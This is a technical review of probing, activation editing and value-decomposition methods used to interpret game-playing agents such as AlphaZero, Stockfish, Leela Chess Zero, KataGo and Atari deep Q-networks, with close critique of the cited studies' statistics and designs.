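*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, reports that concepts generally become harder to detect in deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probe accuracy reached 85 per cent in early layers but typically fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do and deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

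The six concepts come from a suite of 1,500 positions that experts selected to illustrate strategic themes. The researchers trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15:

- a sparse concept vector, trained to give positions with the concept a higher score than positions without it
- a logistic regression, which classifies single positions
- a small neural network that uses the activations for the whole input sequence

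The probes were also tested on 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-rank pieces are shuffled, making memorised openings useless. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the first two probes, both trained on standard chess.

| Concept | Vector, standard | Vector, Chess960 | Logistic, standard | Logistic, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |
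| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |

The 85 per cent figure probably overstates how well the probes classify positions. A concept vector has no cut-off between "present" and "absent", so its accuracy appears to be the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and ranking a pair is easier than classifying a single position. If the scores for positions with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, ranking 85.7 per cent of pairs correctly corresponds to classifying about 77 per cent of single positions correctly.

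The high accuracy in early layers may also come from the model's input, which includes a candidate move as well as the position. Lomasov and colleagues recorded the activations for the move that the model preferred, and some of the concepts almost describe a move. If the preferred move pushes the f-pawn, for example, a probe could identify "advancing the f, g or h pawns" from the move alone. This information would be easiest to read soon after it enters the network, and might fade as later layers combine it with the rest of the position. The two concepts least tied to one kind of move, open lines and centre control, have the lowest scores, which fits this explanation. Replacing the preferred move with a random legal one would test it.

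Small samples are another problem. The AlphaZero probes had at least 50,000 training positions, while this suite has 1,500 positions across all its themes, and Chess960 adds only 40 per concept. The small neural network had the most information but the lowest accuracy on standard chess, as one would expect if it had too little data. Experts also chose each position to illustrate a particular theme, so if the examples "without" a knight outpost include positions chosen for other themes, some of them may contain one anyway.

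Lomasov and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy on Chess960 as a sign that the model memorised patterns. Their abstract reports a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, but the drops in the results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three probes, averaging about 8. Some loss is normal when the test positions come from a different source. They don't report results for an untrained network, so the study can't show how much of the early accuracy came from training.

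The decline across layers may be real, but it doesn't show that deeper layers stop using human concepts. The network could be discarding information or re-encoding it. In AlphaZero, most concepts levelled off in the deeper layers instead of declining.

### The concept or something that resembles it

A probe can score highly because the layer encodes a different quantity that correlates with the concept. If a layer encoded only some quantity $A$, the best linear probe for a concept $C$ would have an $r^2$ equal to the square of the correlation between $A$ and $C$, so a correlation of 0.9 would give an $r^2$ of 0.81.

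Any two good evaluations of a chess position are strongly correlated, because both reflect who is winning. Predicting Stockfish's total score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero computes Stockfish's terms and adds them up. The probe may instead be reading AlphaZero's own developing estimate of the result. The errors in positions with queen captures support this interpretation, because the two evaluations should differ there.

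To expose such a mix-up, researchers need positions where the two quantities differ. For example, they could check that a probe detects threats to the queen, and not just an exposed queen, by testing it on positions where the queen is exposed but no piece can capture it.

There is also no $r^2$ threshold above which a concept counts as represented. A middling score may mean that the network computes the concept roughly, that it computes a slightly different concept exactly, or that the sparse probe misses some of the information. McGrath and colleagues note that a probe might be right in half of the positions and completely wrong in the rest, and that the errors could then suggest a better definition of the concept. They give more weight to sharp rises in $r^2$ between layers or checkpoints than to any particular score. Because the probing procedure is the same each time, such a rise must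 come from a change in the activations.

A concept that the network encodes may still have no effect on what it does. Maia-2, which predicts human players' moves, is an unusually clear case because its user can set the player's rating. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that Stockfish's overall evaluation was easier to read from the network's layers at higher ratings, while the bishop pair and the possibility of capturing a queen were about equally easy to read at every rating.

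*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) extended this to 172 yes-or-no concepts, using positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate on average at every rating, while the share of best moves rose from 14.4 per cent in the lowest band to 89.4 per cent in the highest. At ratings too low for Maia-2 to find the best move, 93.7 per cent of its moves failed to deal with the relevant concept, such as a threat to a piece, even though the concept was still readable from the activations.

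## Testing whether the evaluation depends on a decoded concept

A probe can find information in a network's activations that does not affect the value output. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part and earns a reward for every correct decision. The episode ends when no parts are left, or earlier if the agent accepts a defective one.

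Suppose an agent inspecting parts earns 1 for each correct decision, without discounting. If it never makes a mistake, it will earn 3 from any state with three parts left, whether or not the next part is defective. The defect determines the right action but doesn't affect the value. If one network produced both the action and the value, a probe might detect defects perfectly even though the value didn't depend on them.

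AlphaZero's policy and value heads share the 20 blocks that McGrath and colleagues probed, so a probe on those blocks cannot show which head uses a decoded concept. For example, the squares a bishop can reach matter for choosing a move, but the value head might need only a rough count of them, or no information about them at all.

### Separate networks for acting and evaluating

Garcin and colleagues measured how the job of the actor, which chooses actions, differs from that of the critic. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels, using the same algorithm as the Crafter agent. The actor and critic shared internal layers in one version and had separate layers in the other.

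The researchers then estimated the mutual information between the activations and several other quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table gives the change from the shared network.

| Information about | Actor's layers | Critic's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
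| The action taken between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's layers hold about four times as much information as the shared layers about which states follow each other, but only half as much about the agent's actions. This makes sense because a value depends on future states. A feature decoded from the shared layers could therefore be used to estimate value or to choose actions.

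The figures for the return need more cautious interpretation, because a network can hold information about value without computing value. The actor produces no value estimates, yet its layers hold 37 per cent more information about the return than the shared layers do. Garcin and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The critic's estimates influence how the actor learns, and the resulting policy visits states that contain more information about the return. The actor's layers extract about the same fraction of that information as the shared layers did.

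The overlap may be larger in AlphaZero, whose policy head learns to imitate a search that relies on the value head. A researcher could distinguish the two uses by altering the activations that encode a concept and recording both the move probabilities and the value estimate. If only the move probabilities change, the concept probably serves move choice.

### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

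Stockfish's network avoids the problem of shared layers because it only evaluates positions. In 2024 Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, used it to compare what probes can read with what improves play:

1. They trained a regular network for Stockfish 15.1 with the developers' own script, on positions generated by Leela Chess Zero.
2. For each of six concepts, they trained another network from scratch and skipped every position in which the concept was true. According to Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, the program replaced the skipped positions with others, so the batches stayed the same size. Each network took about 12 hours on one graphics card.
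3. Each of these networks played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths (14, 15 and 16).

| Positions left out of training | Score against the regular network | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
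| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The order largely agrees with chess theory, which values a pair of bishops much more than a pair of knights. The researchers invented the concept of five dark-square pawns because they expected it to be irrelevant, and its Elo loss is indistinguishable from zero.

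Piece values fitted to each network's evaluations were used to check that the training had changed what was intended. Training without queen advantages lowered the queen's value by about half a pawn, and training without bishop-pair advantages lowered the second bishop's value. Training without knight-pair advantages made the network overvalue the second knight. Training without rook-pair advantages hardly changed the second rook's value.

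A drop of half a pawn is small for a network that never trained on a position in which only one side had a queen. The network may have learned the queen's worth from positions where a player was about to lose one, since the scores of those positions already reflected the loss. Rare positions with two queens against one could also have helped. Leaving the positions that show a concept out of the training data doesn't necessarily prevent the network from learning the concept.

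The Elo losses show how much those positions contribute to Stockfish's strength. They are less direct evidence about the regular network's evaluation, because they compare two different networks. Leaving out positions can also remove information about more than the concept. When only one side has a queen, the other often has two rooks or several minor pieces, so the weaker network may have learned less about these trades.

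The concepts also differ in how common they are, and skipping positions with the most common one removed nearly 14 per cent of the dataset. Skipping the same number of random positions would show how much of each loss comes from having less varied data. The margins in the table don't cover differences between training runs, and Pálsson and Björnsson report no repeated runs.

### Probe accuracy and playing strength

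Probes trained on activations after the network's second layer, using a million positions from human games, decoded bishop-pair and knight-pair advantages almost equally well. However, the bishop-pair advantage was worth about twice as many Elo points. Ranking the concepts by probe accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

For the four less important concepts, probes on the retrained networks were about as accurate as those on the regular network. The network trained without knight-pair advantages had no examples from which to learn their effect on the result, but a probe could still detect them, presumably by combining information about the individual knights. For queen and bishop-pair advantages, accuracy fell noticeably.

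The table shows how three probe-based measures correlate with the Elo losses. The neural probe had two hidden layers of 100 and 10 units.

| Type of probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Drop in accuracy after retraining | Gain over an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Each correlation is calculated from only six concepts. The usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of −0.28 to 0.96 for the linear probe's correlation of 0.69, and 0.43 to 0.99 for the neural probe's 0.92. The data therefore can't establish that one measure is better than the other.

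Pálsson and Björnsson also used each measure to predict the Elo loss for one concept from the other five. Predictions from linear probe accuracy were off by 9.6 points on average, barely better than the 10.2 points from guessing the mean of the other five losses. Predictions from the drop in the neural probe's accuracy were off by only 3.7 points.

That drop is the most promising measure, but it requires retraining a network for each concept, and a researcher who has done that can measure the Elo loss by playing games. The drop and the Elo loss also come from the same retrained network, so an unusually disruptive training run could increase both.

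### What linear probes miss

Pálsson and Björnsson tested the probes themselves on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input was 768 yes-or-no values, one for each type and colour of piece on each square. The network compressed these into 32 numbers, and by the end of training it reconstructed the input with 99.7 per cent accuracy.

Any information in the reconstruction must have passed through the 32 numbers, so the researchers knew the numbers contained it. They probed both layers throughout training for whether White had a queen and whether that queen stood on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy at the compressed layer levelled off and then fell, while accuracy at the reconstructed layer was still rising or had already reached 100 per cent. The neural probe followed the true trend much better.

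When a linear probe's accuracy declines, the network may have encoded the information more compactly, as may have happened with the concepts that became harder for linear probes to decode in AlphaZero's deeper layers. A neural probe's success is also ambiguous, because the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the concept.

A linear probe is better for testing what information the next layer can use immediately, because each unit in an ordinary layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. A neural probe can also detect information that is not linearly readable, which may need several more layers of processing before it affects the output. Neither probe shows that the network uses the information it decodes.

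### Forced wins in Hex

Behavioural tests check whether an agent acts on a concept when the game depends on it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined such tests with probes on an AlphaZero-style agent that played Hex on a 9 by 9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges.

One of the nine concepts was the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and connect the pieces. The researchers placed a bridge at a random location and joined its ends to the player's edges. They gave the opponent a chain that would win if the player failed to respond, and added random pieces to make the position valid. The opponent then filled one cell of the bridge. The agent passed the test if it completed the connection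 and won.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven concepts of this kind. It did worse on the other two, which concern cells that a player should leave empty because filling them cannot help. It wasted a move in about a quarter of these tests. This doesn't prove that it failed to recognise such cells, because a wasted move doesn't change the result when the player is winning anyway.

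The agent's play generally began to improve before the probes did. Moves chosen with search improved first, then moves chosen from the policy output alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search discovers a concept and the network later learns it by imitating the search. Good play by the whole agent is therefore weak evidence that its network encodes the concept.

In the trained network, probes most easily decoded concepts related to an immediate win from the final layers, and concepts with longer-term uses from the middle layers. One proposed explanation is that the immediate concepts feed directly into the choice of move. If so, these concepts may matter little for the value, even though a probe finds them in the shared layers.

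These tests do not alter the network, but an agent can pass them for the wrong reason. Every forced win requires the agent to interrupt a chain that is about to win, so a general habit of blocking would often be enough. Lovering and colleagues also did not check whether the agent fails on the same boards where a probe fails to detect the concept. The tests examine the agent's moves, but the same boards could be used to test its evaluations. Before the agent replies, the value should be high if the second cell of the bridge is empty and low if the opponent already holds it.

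### Editing a chess model's activations

A more direct approach is to change the activations a probe reads and see whether the model's output changes to match. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) did this in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, using a language model trained only on the moves of 94 million online games. The model is never given the board position, but linear probes could read from its activations which piece stood on each square.

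For each test, the researchers took the square that the model rated most likely to come next in the move sequence. They then tried to erase the piece on that square from the model's activations $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \gamma\,\mathbf{w},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the probe's weight vector for that piece on that square and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit. Much weaker edits had little effect, and much stronger ones produced nonsense.

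The measure of success was the share of probability that the model assigned to legal continuations on the board without the piece. The probe's edit raised this share from 0.41 to 0.89. Random edits of the same size left the model's first choice unchanged in 98.75 per cent of cases, compared with 0.05 per cent for the probe's edit. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

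An edit could score close to 1 on legality just by suppressing the model's most probable square, without changing anything else the model represents about the board. The model typically gave that square about 60 per cent of its probability, and most of the rest went to continuations that were still legal with the piece removed.

One example is better evidence that the model uses its representation of the board. After White's king's pawn and Black's queen's pawn had each advanced two squares, the model assigned a probability of 75.8 per cent to capturing Black's pawn. Davis and colleagues then edited the activations as if Black had advanced the king's pawn instead, which would leave White's advanced pawn blocked and with nothing to capture. After the edit, the model assigned almost no probability to moving that pawn, and its most probable move was with White's queen's pawn. The edit concerned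 only Black's pawns, so it must have affected White's options through the model's representation of the position.

The researchers also tried adding a scaled copy of the model's own activations from six tokens later, where each token is usually one square of a move. The model's output then suited neither position, with 55 per cent of the probability on legal continuations for the original board and 62 per cent for the later one. Even activations that the model produces naturally can disrupt it when added at the wrong point.

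This model has no value output, so the experiment can show an effect on moves but not on evaluations. A researcher could apply the same edit to AlphaZero's shared layers and record both $v$ and the move probabilities.

### Damage to other concepts

An edit based on a probe can change concepts other than its target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe puts some weight on other features even in a setup designed to favour the target concept's features. This matters in chess because concepts often occur together.

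Suppose one activation $q$ is 1 when the queen is under threat, another activation $k$ is 1 when the king is exposed, and the value is simply $-k$. Because the two dangers often coincide, a probe for queen threats might learn the direction $\mathbf{u} = (0.8, 0.6)$. Removing that direction from a position with both dangers gives

$$(1,1) - 1.4 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (-0.12,\ 0.16).$$

The value rises from −1 to −0.16, so a researcher would conclude that the evaluation depends heavily on threats to the queen, although it depends only on the king. The edit may also leave the value unchanged even though the concept matters, if the network has a second copy of the concept that the probe doesn't use.

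In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues measured both problems in BERT, an early language model. They edited its representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used separate probes to check the result. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed that property, and selectivity measures how well it preserved another, here whether a nearby noun was singular or plural. Both range from 0 to 1.

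In the last layer, a method that switched singular to plural had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. A related method, which used the same classifiers to remove the information, had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. An edit guided by a neural probe had a completeness of 0.89 but a selectivity of only 0.40, so the more flexible probe caused more damage in this layer. But in the early and middle layers, edits guided by neural probes were the most reliable.

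Canby and colleagues suggest that removing a concept works badly because the result has no natural counterpart, since an English subject must be either singular or plural. The same reasoning favours switching in chess. A side either has both bishops or doesn't, so an edit from one state to the other is at least meant to produce activations that could come from real positions.

Some chess concepts cannot change independently of each other, even on the board. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack and cannot move out of danger without exposing the king to check. Editing the activations might change one concept without the other, but the result may not correspond to any legal position.

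### The expected answer through the wrong pathway

Edits can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the origin. Such an edit is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if the unusual activations trigger a computation that plays no part in ordinary inputs and happens to produce the expected answer.

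Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so they could tell exactly when an edit relied on one. One method they tested searches for the edit most likely to produce a chosen answer. When the planted pathway made individual units behave abnormally, 81 to 100 per cent of this method's successes in a task of choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on that pathway. Simple measures of how far the edited activations lay from natural ones did not identify these cases.

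Hidden pathways seem to matter less in most of the unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on abnormal activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the exception, the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task when the search excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Edits taken directly from a probe may carry less risk than searched ones, because the probe is trained to read a concept, not to force an output.

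Liu and Chen propose a check that could be adapted to value networks. After editing a concept, researchers would hold each later activation within the range it normally takes in positions with a similar value output. If the change in value disappears, it probably depended on abnormal activity. If it remains, the edit is better evidence that the evaluation uses the concept, but not proof, because Liu and Chen's check was unreliable when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural.

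## What one number leaves out about the expected future

A chess network's value output is an average over possible futures, and many different sets of futures have the same average. Editing the network's activations may establish that the value depends on king safety, but not which possible futures the value reflects. The same drop in value could reflect a small chance of being mated soon or a near-certain loss of a pawn later on.

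### Different futures with the same value

A chess value of 0 does not distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing, and games with rewards along the way add further ambiguities. The value can be written as

$$V(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \sum_x x \, P(r_{t+k+1} = x),$$

where each possible reward contributes its discount, its size $x$ and its probability, all multiplied together. The total doesn't reveal the separate factors.

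With a discount factor of 0.99, an even chance of a reward of 1 on the next step has a value of 0.5. A certain reward of 1 that arrives 69 steps later has almost the same value, since $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$. Doubling a reward and halving its probability also leaves the value unchanged, so a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a reward of 2 with probability 0.4 both contribute 0.8.

A value therefore mixes what an agent expects with what its designers reward. Suppose a Crafter agent's value rises by 0.5 when a diamond comes into view. If collecting the diamond earns a reward of 1, the rise could mean the agent has an even chance of collecting it soon. If the reward were 2, the same rise would mean a one in four chance. Chess avoids most of this problem because the rules fix the rewards and AlphaZero does not discount them, but the ambiguity about draws remains.

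### Win, draw and loss in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) began with a single value output, like AlphaZero's. Its developers replaced this with three outputs in February 2019 (Lc0, 2023), and *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (Lc0, 2020) reports that all Lc0 networks since July 2019 have had them. The last layer produces three numbers, which a softmax function turns into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss (Lc0, *Neural network topology*).

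The old value can still be computed as $P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$. In one example from Lc0, the probabilities of a win, draw and loss are 39.5, 32.4 and 28.1 per cent, which gives a value of 0.114. A position with an 11.4 per cent chance of winning and no chance of losing would have the same value, although nearly nine in ten of its games would be draws.

Two drawn games from a computer championship illustrate the difference. In one, Leela's draw probability was high from early on. In the other, it stayed below 50 per cent until move 50, and Leela gave both sides good winning chances, while Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22. A single result is compatible with almost any probabilities, so these games don't test Leela's accuracy. Testing that would require collecting many positions with the same predicted draw probability, for example 40 per cent, and checking whether about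 that share ended in draws.

Separate probabilities also make it possible to change what a draw is worth. If a draw counts as $d$, the value becomes

$$V_d = P(\text{win}) + d\,P(\text{draw}) - P(\text{loss}).$$

Suppose one move gives a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of a draw, while another gives 50 per cent wins, 10 per cent draws and 40 per cent losses. With a draw valued at $d = 0$, both moves have a value of 0.1. If the player must win, a draw is as bad as a loss, so $d = -1$ and the values become −0.8 and 0. The second move is now better, which nobody could have worked out from the original values alone.

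Leela's search normally scores a draw as $d = 0$, so it ranks moves with the same value equally, however likely a draw is. Since March 2020 users have been able to change this score, but the developers found that doing so had little effect on Leela's choice of openings. Changing $d$ also does not change the predicted probabilities of a win, draw or loss, although players who needed a win would take more risks and draw less often.

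*On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) explains that in April 2020 Leela gained another output, which predicts the number of half-moves left in the game. This restores some of the information about timing that the value leaves out, since a mate in five moves and a won endgame that takes eighty can both have values near 1. Once the value passes a threshold, the search can use the estimate to prefer quicker wins. But the estimate is also a single number, so an average of 60 half-moves could mean that the game will last about 60, or that it is equally likely to last 20 or 100.

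Both additions required new networks with new outputs. They can't be computed from the single value of a finished AlphaZero network.

### Score and territory in KataGo

The board game Go allows a finer breakdown. Players take turns placing stones, and at the end each player scores 1 for every point on the board they occupy or surround. The second player also receives compensation, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an AlphaZero-style program that predicts the result, how much each side might win by, and who will own each point.

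KataGo plays its training games to the end, without resigning, so every game supplies a final board and score. For ownership, training minimises

$$-w_o \sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat o(l,p),$$

where $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it. $\hat o$ is the network's prediction, and $w_o$ is a small weight. For the score, the network gives a probability for every possible final difference. One training term rewards probability on the exact score. Another compares cumulative probabilities, so that a near miss costs less than a wild one. If the true margin is 5 points, a confident prediction of 6 costs much less under this second term than a confident prediction of 20.

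If a point counts as 1 when the player owns it and −1 when the opponent does, adding up the expected ownership of every point and adjusting for komi gives the expected score difference. Expected ownership therefore shows how much each point contributes to the expected score. It does not determine the chance of winning, which also depends on how the outcomes in different areas are correlated.

A player can have a positive expected score and still be likely to lose. In an example that Spight quotes in *Score mean versus probability*, a player wins by 50 points if an attack on a large group succeeds and loses by 2 if it fails. If the attack works one time in ten, the player's expected score is $0.1 \times 50 - 0.9 \times 2 = 3.2$ points, even though the player loses nine times out of ten.

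These extra predictions also improve KataGo's play. In training runs of about two days, removing the ownership and score targets lowered its rating from 1,329 to 1,139. Without them, KataGo would need about 1.65 times as much training to reach a given strength. Wu's explanation is that an ownership map shows which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas a loss alone does not.

The score predictions influence KataGo's choice of moves directly. Its search maximises the expected sum of two terms. One is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the other is

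$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right),$$

where $x$ is the final score difference, $x_0$ is the predicted average in the current position and $b$ is the width of the board. For most of the main training run $c$ was 0.4, so finishing 19 points above expectation on a 19 by 19 board added 0.2, a tenth of the difference between winning and losing. The ownership map does not appear in this calculation. It affects KataGo's moves through training, because it shapes layers that the other outputs share.

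### Whose future the network predicts

A self-play network predicts the results of games between players like itself rather than the result of perfect play, which may explain why Stockfish and Leela disagreed about the drawn chess game. Stockfish's 0.0 and Leela's substantial winning chances could both be right if the position was a draw with perfect play but players of Leela's strength often made mistakes in it.

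The difference became a practical problem for KataGo. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a discussion with spook and Spight about what KataGo's average score means, Wu (lightvector) describes a hypothetical position in which KataGo loses to itself by 20 points on average. A simple move would certainly lose, but by only about 4 points. KataGo chooses a complicated move that usually loses by much more but occasionally wins. It is therefore 20 points behind on average when it plays itself, although 4 extra points would make the game fair.

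Passing on the first move had a similar effect. KataGo's estimate of the average score fell by about 20 points, although about 14 points of compensation would have made the game fair again. Wu attributes the other 6 to points that KataGo would give up later in exchange for better winning chances. The estimate also varied between versions of KataGo because some took more risks than others.

Wu solved this by training a new output to predict how many points would make the game even. Later in the thread, with dfan, Yakago and TelegraphGo, Wu decided to show this number to users but keep the old self-play score in the search. So someone who uses KataGo's displayed lead to explain its moves is looking at a different number from the one that helps choose them.

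Version 0.30 of Leela, released in 2023, can adjust its predicted win, draw and loss probabilities to the two players' ratings. It predicts fewer draws for weaker players and shifts the probabilities towards the higher-rated side. The adjustment is a formula applied to the network's outputs, not a prediction learned from weaker players' games. The developers warn that the search will still find tactics beyond the strength the user specifies.

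A forecast that is accurate when a network plays itself can be badly wrong against a different opponent. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites work by Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to exploit specific weaknesses in KataGo. These programs won more than 99 per cent of their games against KataGo when it played without search.

### Predicting each reward separately

Outside board games, an agent may collect many rewards in an episode, and their timing matters for understanding its choices. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can take one of two paths. On the first, it collects four coins, one after another, each worth 1. On the second, it collects a treasure chest worth 4, which it reaches when it would have reached the last coin.

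The drone compares the paths by their action values. An action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. With a discount factor of 0.95, the path to the coins has a value of 3.52 and the path to the chest 3.26. These values are close, and neither is enough to tell whether the drone expects one large reward or several small ones.

Temporal reward decomposition replaces the single action value with a list of the next $N$ expected rewards, plus one entry for everything later:

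$$\mathbf{q}(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+2}],\ \dots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[r_{t+N}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=N}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}\Big]\Big)$$

The entries add up to $Q(s,a)$, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations. For the drone, the lists are (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for the coins and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for the chest.

Towers and colleagues trained the list as follows:

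1. After each step, the network produces a list for every action available in the new state. The training program selects the action whose list has the largest sum.
2. It multiplies that list by $\gamma$ and moves each entry one place later, because a reward one step after the new state is two steps after the old one. The last two entries merge.
3. It puts the reward that the agent has just received in first place.
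4. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of each entry separately.

Training only on the total did not recover the correct list, since any list with the right sum would have had no error.

The researchers tested the method on deep Q-networks, agents that estimate the value of every action and usually take the action with the highest value. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games, first for 1 million steps on the original agents' stored experience and then for 4 million steps of new play. The retrained agents approached the originals' performance. In one set of runs they slightly exceeded it, scoring 399 points against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. The extra training could account for those gains.

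The agents in these games learn from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. Where the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, the expected reward is also the probability of getting a reward. In one Space Invaders position, the agent predicted a reward about every 8 or 9 steps. The first two stood out clearly at 6 and 15 steps ahead, while later ones were spread over several steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent expected a reward sooner if it fired immediately than if it waited, but its predictions after that were nearly the same either way.

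The method can also show which parts of the screen matter for near and distant rewards. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The ball had the most influence on the prediction for the next step, while the bricks mattered more for the prediction 40 steps ahead.

But forty steps cover only part of the value. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so if rewards arrived at a steady rate, the final entry would hold 67 per cent of the value ($0.99^{40}$). The researchers also describe a version in which each entry covers several steps. With forty entries of five steps each, the final entry would hold only 13 per cent, but the timing would be less exact.

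Each entry is still an average. A probability of 0.5 at both 23 and 24 steps could mean one reward that is sure to come at one of those steps, or two independent rewards that each have an even chance. In games with rewards of different sizes, the entries would again mix size and probability.

The retrained agent uses these predictions to choose its actions. It adds up each list and usually takes the action with the largest total. Its action values came close to the original agent's, but two agents can have the same totals and still predict rewards at different times. The lists are therefore better evidence about the retrained agent than about the original, which the researchers set out to explain.

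### Recording expected states during training

The reward an agent expects may not show how it will get that reward. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that first goes up or down. On either branch, it then chooses between a final action with a reward of 2 and one with a reward of 1. Without discounting, going up and going down both have a value of 2, so the value at the start cannot show which way the agent expects to go.

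Yau and colleagues conclude that, in general, no method can recover the future an agent expects from the trained agent. Their example proves only that the values alone do not determine this future. A researcher could also run the agent forward to see where it goes, or look for future moves in its activations. Yau and colleagues respond to the first suggestion that a simulation shows what happens when the agent acts now, while the values reflect what it experienced in training.

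Their solution is to record the expected states as the agent learns. For each state and action, the agent keeps a "belief map" $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$, which holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every state-action pair. Whenever ordinary Q-learning updates a value, the map gets a matching update:

$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

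Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is 1 for the current pair and 0 for all others, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent takes a final action with a reward of 2. The action's value rises from 0 to 0.2, and its entry in the map, which records expected visits, rises from 0 to 0.1. Multiplying the expected visits by the reward gives $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, which matches the new value. Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds after every update if the agent stores its values in a table, the values and the map both start at zero, and each reward depends only on the state and action.

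In a blackjack experiment, researchers trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent's map of expected outcomes showed too high a chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why the agent stopped drawing too early. A simulation with a fair deck would have shown the correct odds, so it would not have revealed this error.

In another test, an agent drove a taxi around a small grid. The maps for its best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, a real case of the ambiguity in the two-choice example.

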